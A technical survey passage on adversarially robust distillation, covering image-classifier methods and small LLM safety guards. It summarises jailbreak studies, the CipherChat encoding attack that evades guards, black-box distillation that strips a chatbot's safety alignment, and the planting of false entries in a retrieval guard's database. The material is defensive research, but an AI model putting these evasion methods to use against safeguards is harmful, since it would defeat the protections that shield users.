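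The same effect may explain why the WideResNet teachers did so badly. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet scored eight points above its teacher on clean pictures, so it hadn't copied the teacher closely. A network that large can fit its training pictures almost perfectly, so its soft labels for them are nearly the true labels. The WideResNet student's scores (92.49% clean, 5.46% attacked) are close to those of the ResNet18 student that trained with a 10% weight on true labels. Goldblum and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results show that a teacher's robust accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness it will pass on.

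The method failed on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The teacher's robust accuracy was 28.36% and the student's was 1.30%, and the student classified only a quarter of the clean pictures correctly. Giving the true labels a 5% weight raised the student's clean accuracy to 76% but cut its robust accuracy to almost zero.

Even where clean distillation worked, its main advantage was speed. It took about 5 hours on one graphics processor, while adversarial training of the same small network took 41. But the MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained directly on attacked CIFAR-10 images reached 46.90% robust accuracy, higher than any student in the first table.

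There is little reason to expect a guard model to inherit robustness in this way. Training on hard labels, as was done for the guards of Lee and colleagues and of Cruz Filho and colleagues, gives the student no direct information about the teacher's margins. Responding gradually to small input changes also protects a model less in text, where an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

### Defensive distillation

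In 2015, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation to protect networks from attack. They trained one network at a high temperature, trained a second of the same design on its soft labels, and used the second at a temperature of 1. It held up against an attack that changes a small number of pixels, but Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016 and 2017 with three kinds of attack, one limiting the number of altered pixels, one the largest change to any pixel, and one the overall size of the change. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to gradient masking, which hides the gradients an attack relies on without removing the model's errors.

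Masking happens because training at a high temperature makes the logits very large. To give a probability of 98.2% at T = 20, a two-class network needs logits 80 apart, because they must still differ by 4 after being divided by 20. At T = 1, the same logits give the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. The gradient of the loss is about as small, so it gives almost no guidance to an attack that follows it. An attacker who knows this can divide the logits by 20 again to recover a usable gradient and find pictures that fool the network, since masking doesn't remove them.

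The students of the ordinary ResNet18 in the first table are a test of this idea. Goldblum and colleagues distilled them at a temperature of 30, and PGD fooled them on every image.

### Three reasons a language model may fail

A distilled language model may do badly under attack because its teacher wasn't robust or because its training data contained no examples of the right behaviour. It may also have behaved well before distillation and got worse during it, since student language models often start as finished chatbots with safety training of their own. To separate these causes, a tester needs the teacher's score on the same attacks, a description of the training data, and the student's score before distillation.

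The experiments that allow this comparison tested chatbots, which are supposed to refuse harmful requests themselves, rather than guards. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model with 7 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers for about $12, using LoRA, which keeps a model's existing weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Then they gave 50 harmful medical requests to each model and used a version of Llama Guard to classify the answers. It flagged 43 of the student's answers as unsafe (86%), 33 of the teacher's (66%) and 23 from Llama 3 before distillation (46%).

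All three causes are present here. The teacher was unsafe on most of the requests, the harmless questions gave the student no examples of refusing, and the student was 40 points worse than before its training. The teacher's weakness can't fully explain the student's results. The two models received different verdicts on ten requests, and the student gave the unsafe answer on all ten, since its 43 unsafe answers exceed the teacher's 33 by exactly ten. If each model were equally likely to be the unsafe one, the same model would be unsafe on all ten about once in 500 times.

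Larger tests gave similar results. On 5,000 machine-written variations, the student gave unsafe answers 65% of the time, the teacher 49% and the original Llama 3 48%. Jahan and Sun also ran an adaptive attack against the teacher on 100 requests and replayed the resulting prompts to the student, which gave an unsafe answer to every one.

These figures warrant caution, though. The student was slightly larger than its teacher, so the experiment doesn't test compression. It was also a poor copy. On harmless questions, its answers scored 0.42 on one standard measure of similarity in meaning to the teacher's, while the untouched Llama 3's scored 0.50. The safety measures also conflict. By a separate count, the teacher gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 harmful requests, yet Llama Guard flagged 33 of its responses, so at least 26 of the flagged responses must have been counted as refusals.

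### When the training data does contain refusals

Adding refusals to a student's training data can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get a chatbot to answer something it should refuse) in ten languages. They had OpenAI's o1-mini respond and used LoRA to train three smaller chatbots on its responses, most of which were refusals. They then tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of these prompts.

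| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, both clearly worse than before, while Llama's small rise could have been due to chance. Gemma's rate was 19.8% when they trained all its weights instead of using LoRA, so LoRA did not cause the increase. Three students with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

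The teacher was robust on this test and the students' training data included examples of refusals, so the most likely explanation is that the students lost some of the safety they started with. Zhang and colleagues suggest that narrow training overwrote earlier learning. The students also lost between 5 and 8 points on GSM8K, which was unrelated to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also blame the kind of refusals the teacher wrote. Another model judged 57% to be simple refusals and 33% to be borderline, meaning they discussed a sensitive subject at length but stayed safe. A student copying a borderline response may learn to engage with the subject without learning where the teacher stopped. When they trained on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's increase shrank to 7 points. The drop in arithmetic scores remained. Selecting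 simple refusals also removed over 40% of the training data, so some of the improvement may have come from less training.

Part of Qwen's increase may have a different cause, because some of its original "safety" was just an inability to answer in Swahili. Before training, it answered 87% of the Swahili prompts with text that made no sense or missed the point, which the judge counted as invalid, not unsafe. After training, that share fell by about 10 points and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

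Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They tested 59 chatbots of up to 5 billion parameters with 70 harmful questions, asked directly and through 11 kinds of jailbreak. On average, 61% of the models gave harmful answers more than 40% of the time. But some of the weakest models gave harmful answers less often under elaborate attacks than to plain questions, because they lost track of the request and replied with something irrelevant. The 1-billion-parameter MobiLlama gave harmful answers to 64% of direct questions but to only 9% under an attack spread over several turns of conversation. A guard that loses track of a request gets no such benefit, because if it fails to recognise a disguised prompt as harmful, it passes the prompt on to a chatbot that may understand it.

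Training data seemed to make a large difference among the distilled models in the study. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which learned from the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 27% of direct questions, and the 7-billion version to 51%. Their reasoning nearly always began by working out how to do what the question asked, without considering whether to refuse. Wang and colleagues also tested two other 1.5-billion students that learned from the same family of teachers and whose training data included explicit reasoning about safety. Averaged over all the attacks, these gave harmful answers 6.7% and 1.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion student.

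This is the clearest evidence here that examples of the right behaviour in the distillation data can make a small model much safer, although Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as largely observational. They compared finished models that may differ in other ways, and an attack success rate of 1.6% doesn't measure how many harmless questions the model also refuses. The comparison also depends on which attacks are used. DeepSeek's student did worse on direct questions than the ordinary Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, which answered 13% and 14% of them harmfully. Averaged over all the attacks, it did better than both, at 28.9% compared with 40.5% and 43.2%.

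## How are attacks built into the training?

Robust distillation attacks the student throughout training and teaches it to keep giving the teacher's answers. With images, a program can compute a new attack on a picture each time the student trains on it. This is much harder with text, so builders of guard models usually collect or generate hostile prompts in advance and train on those.

### The objective for images

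In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities p(x) for a picture x. In robust distillation, it has to match them for every picture an attacker could make from x:

minimise the average over x of [ max KL(p(x) ‖ q(x + δ)) ], where δ changes no pixel by more than ε

Here δ is the change to the picture, and q(x + δ) gives the student's probabilities for the changed picture. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, which is the permitted change that moves the student's output furthest from its target. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this maximum. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so training approximates it with PGD.

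In 2019, Goldblum and colleagues introduced a version called adversarially robust distillation (ARD). One training step works like this:

1. The teacher produces a soft label for each clean picture in a batch. An engineer can compute these labels once and store them.
2. PGD attacks each picture. It starts from a small random change and takes ten steps of two brightness levels, each meant to raise the student's loss on the true label, within the usual limit of eight levels.
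3. The student classifies the attacked picture, and the loss compares its probabilities with the teacher's soft label for the clean one.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower that loss. The next batch needs new attacks, because the student has changed.

For example, suppose the teacher rates a clean picture as 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% fox. The student's figures are 78%, 17% and 5%, so the KL divergence is only 0.001 and ordinary distillation would barely change the student. On the attacked picture, the student's figures are 30%, 65% and 5%, and the divergence is 0.565. At a temperature of 1, the gradient (q − p) is −0.50 for cat and +0.50 for dog, so the update raises the student's cat logit and lowers its dog logit. Training on the hard label "cat" would move the logits in the same direction, but toward a cat probability of 100% rather than the teacher's 80%.

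Each training step of Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, so ARD is as slow as adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues tested a faster version that uses each gradient calculation both to improve the attack and to update the weights. With the TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher and the small MobileNetV2 as student, the faster version reached 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 21.69% for clean distillation, which took the same time, and 50.42% for full ARD.

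### How much of the robustness comes from the teacher

ARD outperformed adversarial training on a student of the same size. The results below are for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, under the 20-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student: clean | Student: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | no teacher | 83.59% | 44.79% |
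| ARD, ResNet18 teacher with ordinary training | 0% | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD, ResNet18 teacher with adversarial training | 44.46% | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD, WideResNet teacher trained with TRADES | 56.61% | 82.63% | 50.42% |

A ResNet18 teacher with ordinary training had no robustness to pass on, yet its student reached 44.61% robustness. Most of that robustness therefore came from the attacks used to train the student. Replacing the teacher with a robust network of the same design added 5.6 points.

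The smaller student of the robust ResNet18 also beat its teacher by almost six points, so it can't have simply inherited its robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled the robust ResNet18 into another ResNet18, robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. A robust teacher's soft labels seem to be better training targets than true labels, whether or not the student is smaller. But a more robust teacher helped surprisingly little. The WideResNet was 12 points more robust than the ResNet18, yet using it as the teacher improved the student by only 0.2 points.

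On CIFAR-100, where clean distillation had failed, MobileNetV2 scored 27.64% with ARD and 22.80% with adversarial training, compared with 28.36% for the teacher. ARD's advantage on CIFAR-10 also held against a 1,000-step PGD attack (49.98% vs. 46.51%), so it probably wasn't due to a weak test.

ARD's advantage looks smaller against TRADES, a better form of training without a teacher. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested students with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 49.23% when trained with TRADES and 49.19% when trained with ARD. For MobileNetV2, ARD led by 1.2 points.

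### Changing the target or the attack

Later methods changed what the student has to match, how the attack works, or both.

| Method | What the student learns to match | The teacher's input | What the attack tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD (2019) | The teacher's soft label, sometimes with the true label for the clean picture | Clean picture | Raise the student's loss on the true label |
| RSLAD (2021) | The teacher's soft label, on both the clean and the attacked picture | Clean picture | Move the student's output away from the teacher's soft label |
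| IAD (2021) | A blend of the teacher's soft label and the student's own output on the clean picture | Clean picture for the soft label, attacked picture to set the blend | Raise the student's loss on the true label |
| AdaAD (2023) | The teacher's output on the attacked picture | Attacked picture | Move the student's output away from the teacher's on the same attacked picture |
| IGDM (2023), an addition to other methods | How much the teacher's output differs between two opposite changes | Picture changed in both directions | Whatever the other method's attack does |

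RSLAD, the method of Zi and colleagues, drops true labels. With MobileNetV2 it scored 50.17% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.34% for ARD. It is unclear which of its changes helped. Goldblum and colleagues had already tested two of them separately. Attacks designed to push the student's output away from the teacher's lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness, and an extra distillation term for clean pictures sharply reduced robustness. RSLAD also used a temperature of 1 where ARD used 30, and trained for 300 passes through the data where ARD used 200.

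IAD deals with teachers that are sometimes wrong. It weights the teacher's soft label by the probability the teacher gives the true class on the attacked image. In the simplest setting, if that probability is 90%, the teacher's label gets a weight of 0.9 and the student's own output on the clean image gets 0.1. If the attack also fools the teacher and the probability drops to 20%, the student mostly learns to match its own output on the clean image.

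AdaAD gives the teacher the attacked picture too, so the student learns to change its output as the teacher does, whereas ARD trains the student to keep its output constant as the picture changes. AdaAD is slow because the large teacher has to run at every step of the attack. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) reports 10.6 minutes for each pass through CIFAR-100. Leaving the teacher out of the attack cut that to 2.3 minutes but lowered the student's robust accuracy from 28.06% to 25.62%.

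Their own method, IGDM, matches how steeply the two models' outputs change. Over a small enough region, a network's output f is almost a straight line, so

f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) ≈ 2 × (slope of f at x) · δ

If this difference is the same for student and teacher, so are their slopes along δ. The approximation is good for robust networks. When Lee, Cho and Kim added random noise of up to eight brightness levels to pictures, a straight line left between 1.2% and 1.6% of the output unexplained for three robust teachers. Because δ comes from a new attack each time, training matches the slopes in the directions that matter most to an attacker.

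The 2025 version of their paper compares all five methods on a ResNet-18 student, with AutoAttack as the test.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.52% | 41.12% | 55.80% | 18.86% |
| TRADES | 82.46% | 47.09% | 53.56% | 22.02% |
| ARD | 85.04% | 49.49% | 61.51% | 24.77% |
| IAD | 84.33% | 50.09% | 59.92% | 25.15% |
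| RSLAD | 83.59% | 52.13% | 60.22% | 26.76% |
| AdaAD | 84.74% | 52.79% | 64.43% | 28.06% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 84.83% | 54.02% | 64.44% | 30.32% |
| The teacher itself | 85.21% | 56.94% | 72.58% | 38.83% |

The best student comes within three points of its teacher on CIFAR-10 but is 8.5 points behind on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, matching slopes with IGDM seems to matter more than the choice of base method. Adversarial training with IGDM reached 29.16% there, above AdaAD without it, but the same combination reached only 49.63% on CIFAR-10. The comparison may favour IGDM somewhat, because Lee, Cho and Kim tuned its weight and left the other methods at their original settings.

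Progress since then has been slow. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports 52.46% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, 0.44 points above the best earlier method in its own comparison. Clean accuracy was 1.32 points lower. Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable because the teachers and training schedules differ.

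The methods also look more alike when the attacks don't target the student. *CARD* (2026) tested ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-100 with pictures altered to fool other networks, and AdaAD with IGDM beat ARD by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. When the attacks targeted the student itself, Lee, Cho and Kim found a lead of 3.1 points with one teacher and 5.6 with another.

### Why text needs another route

An attack on an image can make a pixel slightly brighter and still have a valid picture, but in text there is no word halfway between "forge" and "copy". A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to shift those numbers to raise the loss, but the shifted numbers almost never match a real token. An attack can use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, but must then test them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million possible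 single-token replacements, most of which produce nonsense or a different request.

Attacking a text prompt can change what it asks for, so the altered prompt may need a different label. Image training can reuse the original label for every attacked copy, but with text someone has to check each new prompt or have a teacher model label it.

For these reasons, guard models mostly train on hostile prompts that people have written, gathered from earlier attacks, or generated with a language model. This teaches the student about known kinds of attack. But these prompts don't change as the student improves, whereas PGD computes new attacks against the current student at every step.

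### Generated prompts with a large guard's labels

Lee and colleagues trained their guard, described in the first section, partly on generated prompts. They started with WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts and answers, and had a 2-billion-parameter language model write 100,000 more harmful requests. Two other models then wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each request. Llama Guard 3 labelled each request three times, once with each answer and once alone, which made 300,000 new examples. The student was a 435-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a text classifier.

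The student trained with the generated prompts had an average F1 of 0.736, close to the scores of guards with about 7 billion parameters, such as Aegis-Guard (0.704) and WildGuard (0.748). The prompts added little to that score, since the same student reached 0.727 without them. They had a larger effect on the area under the precision–recall curve, which rose from 0.796 to 0.836. This metric measures how well a guard separates harmful from harmless texts across all thresholds.

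On HarmBench, a benchmark from research on automated attacks, adding the generated prompts didn't improve the student's F1, which was 0.833 with them and 0.838 without. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.855. The student and teacher both did well against several well-known jailbreaks, but those attacks were designed to fool chatbots, so the results don't measure how well the guards would handle attacks designed to fool guards.

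The area under the curve kept rising as Lee and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts from 20,000 to 100,000, but the gains shrank. They suspect the prompts had become repetitive, even though the generated data had raised the number of distinct clusters of requests from 65 to 332.

### Training on misleading context

Some guards look up similar prompts before classifying a new one. In a music app, "songs like 'I Deserve to Bleed'" looks like a sign of self-harm to a guard that doesn't recognise the song title. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes ADRAG, a guard from Apple that searches a database of labelled prompts and adds the closest matches to its input.

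Bad matches can mislead this kind of guard. A harmless remark about disliking the colour black may retrieve a racist sentence that uses almost the same words. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the teacher, a text classifier with 395 million parameters, on both good and misleading matches. They had a language model write entries that were ambiguous or contradicted the correct label. They also switched to other search methods, accepted looser matches, and added typing errors. The teacher's loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus a weighted cross-entropy on the disturbed inputs. They describe the method with the min–max formula from image training, but they prepare all the disturbances before training starts, so training doesn't search for the worst-case disturbance against the current model.

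The student has 149 million parameters and learns the teacher's soft labels on prompts with their matches attached. The teacher first trains alone, then both models train together, and finally the teacher stays fixed while the student continues. The training data came from WildGuard (called WildMix in the paper) and Dynahate, a hate-speech collection. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, weighted by class size.

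| Test set | ADRAG student, 149M | ADRAG teacher, 395M | Same base model as the teacher, ordinary training | WildGuard, 7B | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildMix | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.819 |
| Dynahate | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.752 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.641 |
| JailJudge | 0.636 | 0.650 | 0.601 | 0.531 | 0.436 |

The student beat the much larger Llama Guard 3 on WildJailbreak and JailJudge, which both contain jailbreak prompts, but it scored below its teacher on all ten sets that Guo and colleagues used. The gap between student and teacher was 0.2 and 0.4 points on the two sets that matched the training data, but 1.6 points on WildJailbreak and 1.4 on JailJudge. An operator who tested the student only on data that matched its training data would therefore have underestimated how much distillation weakened it against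 jailbreaks.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained only on WildJailbreak to see which parts of the method helped. Averaged over six test sets, the large model scored 0.557 with ordinary training, 0.563 with matches added, and 0.600 when the training included misleading matches. The student scored 0.592. On WildJailbreak, the large model scored 0.950 with or without misleading matches, so the training seems to have protected the guard mainly against its own bad search results. The results on Dynahate support this. There, 71% of the retrieved matches were misleading, and adding matches lowered the score from 0.528 to 0.471. Training on misleading matches raised it to 0.516.

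### Consistent verdicts across paraphrases

A guard can also learn to treat paraphrases alike without labels or a larger teacher. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied guards that judge a chatbot's answers. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% chance of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe.

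A language model with 4 billion parameters generated the training data by answering prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, and paraphrasing its answers. It then filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. The guard scores every version of an answer, and training moves these scores towards a single target chosen for the whole group.

The choice of target affects what the guard learns. Suppose five versions of an answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.51, so training towards the mean would teach the guard that all five are safe. Pinneri and Louizos check whether a few unusually high or low scores skew the distribution. If the outliers are high, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25, and the guard learns that the answer is unsafe. If the outliers are low, the target is the 75th percentile. Targets based on the mean or median lowered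 average accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels.

The method was applied to six existing guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and each was scored on how often at least one paraphrase of an answer reversed its verdict on the original. Averaged over answers the guard had first rated unsafe, uncertain and safe, this rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and from 50.9% to 18.2% for the 1-billion version. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three points for five guards and barely changed for the sixth.

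Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were absent from training, including legal language and pirate talk. After training, all six guards were less likely to reverse their rating of an answer they had first rated clearly unsafe. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, these reversals fell from 85% to 27%. But three of the six raised more false alarms over unusual styles, reversing their rating more often for answers first rated clearly safe. In the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, these reversals rose from 19% to 27%.

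These tests used natural rewording, and Pinneri and Louizos don't claim that their method stops deliberate attacks. A guard can also be consistent but inaccurate, since one that called everything safe would never reverse a verdict. Their two ShieldGemma models were still right on only 49% of BeaverTails after training.

### Mining disagreements

An operator can also find useful training examples by looking for prompts on which the student and teacher disagree. The operator gathers prompts from real traffic, published attacks and generated variations, then runs both models on them. The teacher can run overnight, when no user is waiting. People relabel the prompts that produced disagreement, and the operator adds them to the training data and retrains the student. The new student has different weaknesses, so the operator repeats the process.

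Having reviewers check the prompts on which the student and teacher disagree makes good use of their time. Suppose that out of 100,000 prompts the student misjudges 4,000 and the teacher 3,000, including 2,000 that both get wrong. The models then disagree on 3,000 prompts, and the student is wrong on 2,000 of them. A reviewer who checks 300 disagreements finds about 200 student errors, whereas 300 random prompts would contain about 12. The reviewers' relabelling matters because the teacher's verdict is wrong for the remaining third of the disagreements.

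The method can't find the 2,000 errors that the models share. Once the student has learned from all its other mistakes, its error rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, and in every remaining disagreement the student is right and the teacher is wrong. More rounds with the same prompts and teacher can't correct any more of the student's errors. CipherChat, an ASCII-code attack, is a real example of this problem. It defeated both Llama Guard 3 and the student of Lee and colleagues, so comparing their verdicts would have missed many of the failures.

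There is little evidence on whether repeated rounds keep helping. The closest result is from a single round, in which Lee and colleagues retrained both guards on CipherChat using just 25 harmful requests and answers. They mixed in WildGuardMix examples at every step to preserve what the guards had learned earlier. After 200 steps, the student's area under the precision–recall curve had risen from below 0.5 to above 0.9 on CipherChat and was still above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3 still performed poorly on CipherChat and took about twice as long to train.

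A small guard can learn a new attack quickly once someone has found and labelled it, but it may not recognise the next encoding, and a tenth round may help less than the first. Finding new cases also takes more computation as the student improves. If disagreements fall from 3% of prompts to 0.3%, the operator has to run both models on ten times as many prompts to collect the same number. The operator also needs a separate test set that is never mined for training cases.

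ADRAG can respond to newly discovered attacks more quickly because an operator can add them to its database, and the guard can retrieve them straight away without retraining. Some entries come from users' reports, so an attacker could plant false ones. As a safeguard, Guo and colleagues propose admitting a prompt only when a minimum number of people and grading models have labelled it and all of them agree.

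## Why does the student's robustness stop improving?

A student's robustness often levels off well below its teacher's, and switching to a more robust teacher can lower it. In image experiments, much of the damage comes from training pictures that the student can't learn to classify under attack. When the teacher gives near-certain answers for those pictures, the student memorises their accidental details, which an attacker can exploit. Researchers know much less about what limits distilled text models.

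### When a more robust teacher makes the student worse

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD, their distillation method, to train a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with six teachers in turn. The student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose as the teachers got larger, peaked with a WideResNet about 4.5 times the student's size, and then fell. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, saying that a very large teacher becomes too complex for a small student to copy.

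The experiment can't show that teacher size was the cause. The four smaller teachers were all trained with TRADES, while the two largest were ready-made models from another research group, so the teachers' origin changed along with their size at the point where the student's results began to fall.

Lee and Chung compared more teachers in their work on sample weighting. They distilled each of 15 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers, into a ResNet-18 with six different methods. RobustBench names each model after the first author of its paper. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for eight of the 15 teachers and their students, with the students' accuracy averaged over the six methods. The last column gives the share of attacks on the student that also affect the teacher, which the next part explains.

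| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Students' robust accuracy | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 43.17% | 20% |
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 46.40% | 37% |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 48.10% | 54% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.20% | 68% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 42.05% | 15% |
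| Dai, WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 61.55% | 41.81% | 22% |
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98% |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.37% | 37% |

A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%. For five of the 15 teachers, including the most robust one, the students' average score was lower than that.

The teacher's size doesn't explain the pattern. The Cui, Gowal and Dai teachers share one architecture, but their students differ by six points. The Sehwag teacher has the same architecture as its students, so there is no capacity gap, yet those students did worse than they would have with TRADES alone. Across all 15 teachers, the students' robust accuracy has a correlation of 0.06 with the teacher's size, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation is −0.33 with the teacher's own robust accuracy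 and 0.94 with the share of attacks that transfer.

### Attacks that transfer from student to teacher

To decide whether an attack transfers, Lee and Chung compare the teacher's output on three versions of a picture x: the clean one, one changed by δ_S to fool the student, and one changed by δ_T to fool the teacher itself. Writing f for the teacher's probabilities, the attack transfers if

KL(f(x + δ_S) ‖ f(x)) ≥ KL(f(x + δ_S) ‖ f(x + δ_T))

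The student's attack transfers if it leaves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under the teacher's own attack as to its output on the clean picture. Suppose the teacher gives a clean picture 90% cat and 10% dog, and its own attack changes this to 55% and 45%. If the student's attack changes it to 65% and 35%, the divergence is 0.227 from the clean output and 0.021 from the output under the teacher's own attack, so the attack transfers, even though the teacher still classifies the picture as a cat. If the student's attack only changes it to 88% and 12%, the divergences are 0.002 and 0.255, and the attack doesn't transfer.

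When attacks don't transfer, the teacher's output on the attacked picture usually stays nearly certain. A nearly certain soft label is almost a hard label, so the student loses most of the benefit of the teacher. Lee and Chung measured one consequence by training students on different halves of the data and comparing their outputs under attack. Students of the Gowal teacher differed from each other about 50 times as much as students of the Chen teacher. A student whose behaviour depends that heavily on which pictures it was trained on is likely to do badly on new ones.

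Lee and Chung also varied the confidence of a single teacher's labels, which gives better evidence than the correlation because teachers differ in many ways. They mixed the true labels into the outputs of the Rebuffi teacher, which had produced good students. The more they mixed in, the more the students differed from each other and the more they showed robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data.

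*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that in RSLAD, the original labels favour clean accuracy while the teacher's labels favour robustness. Goldblum and colleagues found the same trade-off in clean distillation.

### Weighting the training pictures

After 90 passes through the whole training set with the Bartoldson teacher, Lee and Chung continued training the student on only the pictures whose attacks transferred. Using these 4,839 pictures gave 44.00% robust accuracy, almost as much as using all 50,000 (44.42%) and more than using the other 45,161 (43.05%). But clean accuracy fell from 84.28% to 80.70%, so the other pictures were still useful.

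Their method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), therefore keeps every picture but gives some more weight. Testing each attack for transfer would require a separate attack on the large teacher, so SAAD uses the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked picture as a substitute:

w = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and 2.30 when it rates all ten CIFAR-10 classes equally likely. A picture the teacher rates 99% cat and 1% dog gets a weight of 0.056. One it rates 50% cat, 30% dog and 20% frog gets 1.03, about 18 times as much.

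The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. Of the earlier methods listed, IGDM, the slope-matching method of Lee, Cho and Kim, has the highest robust accuracy.

| Training method | Bartoldson teacher | Gowal teacher (WideResNet-28-10) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 46.46% | 46.46% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 44.94% | 44.76% |
| AdaAD with IGDM, plus weight averaging | not reported | 48.18% |
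| SAAD, which includes weight averaging | 50.34% | 50.35% |

Weight averaging averages the student's weights over the later part of training, which smooths out late changes. It accounts for 3.4 of the 5.6 points that SAAD gained with the Gowal teacher, and sample weighting accounts for about 2.2. SAAD also did better than IGDM against attacks that use no gradients, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain its lead. Adding a term for clean pictures, weighted towards those where the teacher is most certain, raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% but lowered robustness by 0.6 points.

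Choosing a different teacher helped more. With the Chen WideResNet-34-10 as teacher, AdaAD with IGDM reached 53.45% without sample weighting, about three points above SAAD with either teacher in the table. SAAD is therefore most useful to someone who can't choose the teacher. With the larger Chen teacher, which also produces good students, SAAD led IGDM by only 0.1 points.

Low transfer is also partly an effect of bad training. SAAD raised the share of attacks that transferred to the Bartoldson teacher from 20% to 33%, so the share depends on the student as well as the teacher. Attacks generated from an overfitted student may exploit peculiarities of that student and fail against the teacher. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) describe such measures as "symptoms rather than causes" and look for the causes.

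### Pictures that no training method could teach

Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random starts each. They tested every network on attacked copies of its training pictures, at the point in training where its robust test accuracy was highest. All 60 networks classified the same 21,899 of the 50,000 pictures correctly, and all 60 misclassified another 5,217, which make up the unlearnable set for ResNet-18. Larger networks have smaller unlearnable sets, so bad labels or damaged pictures can't fully explain these failures.

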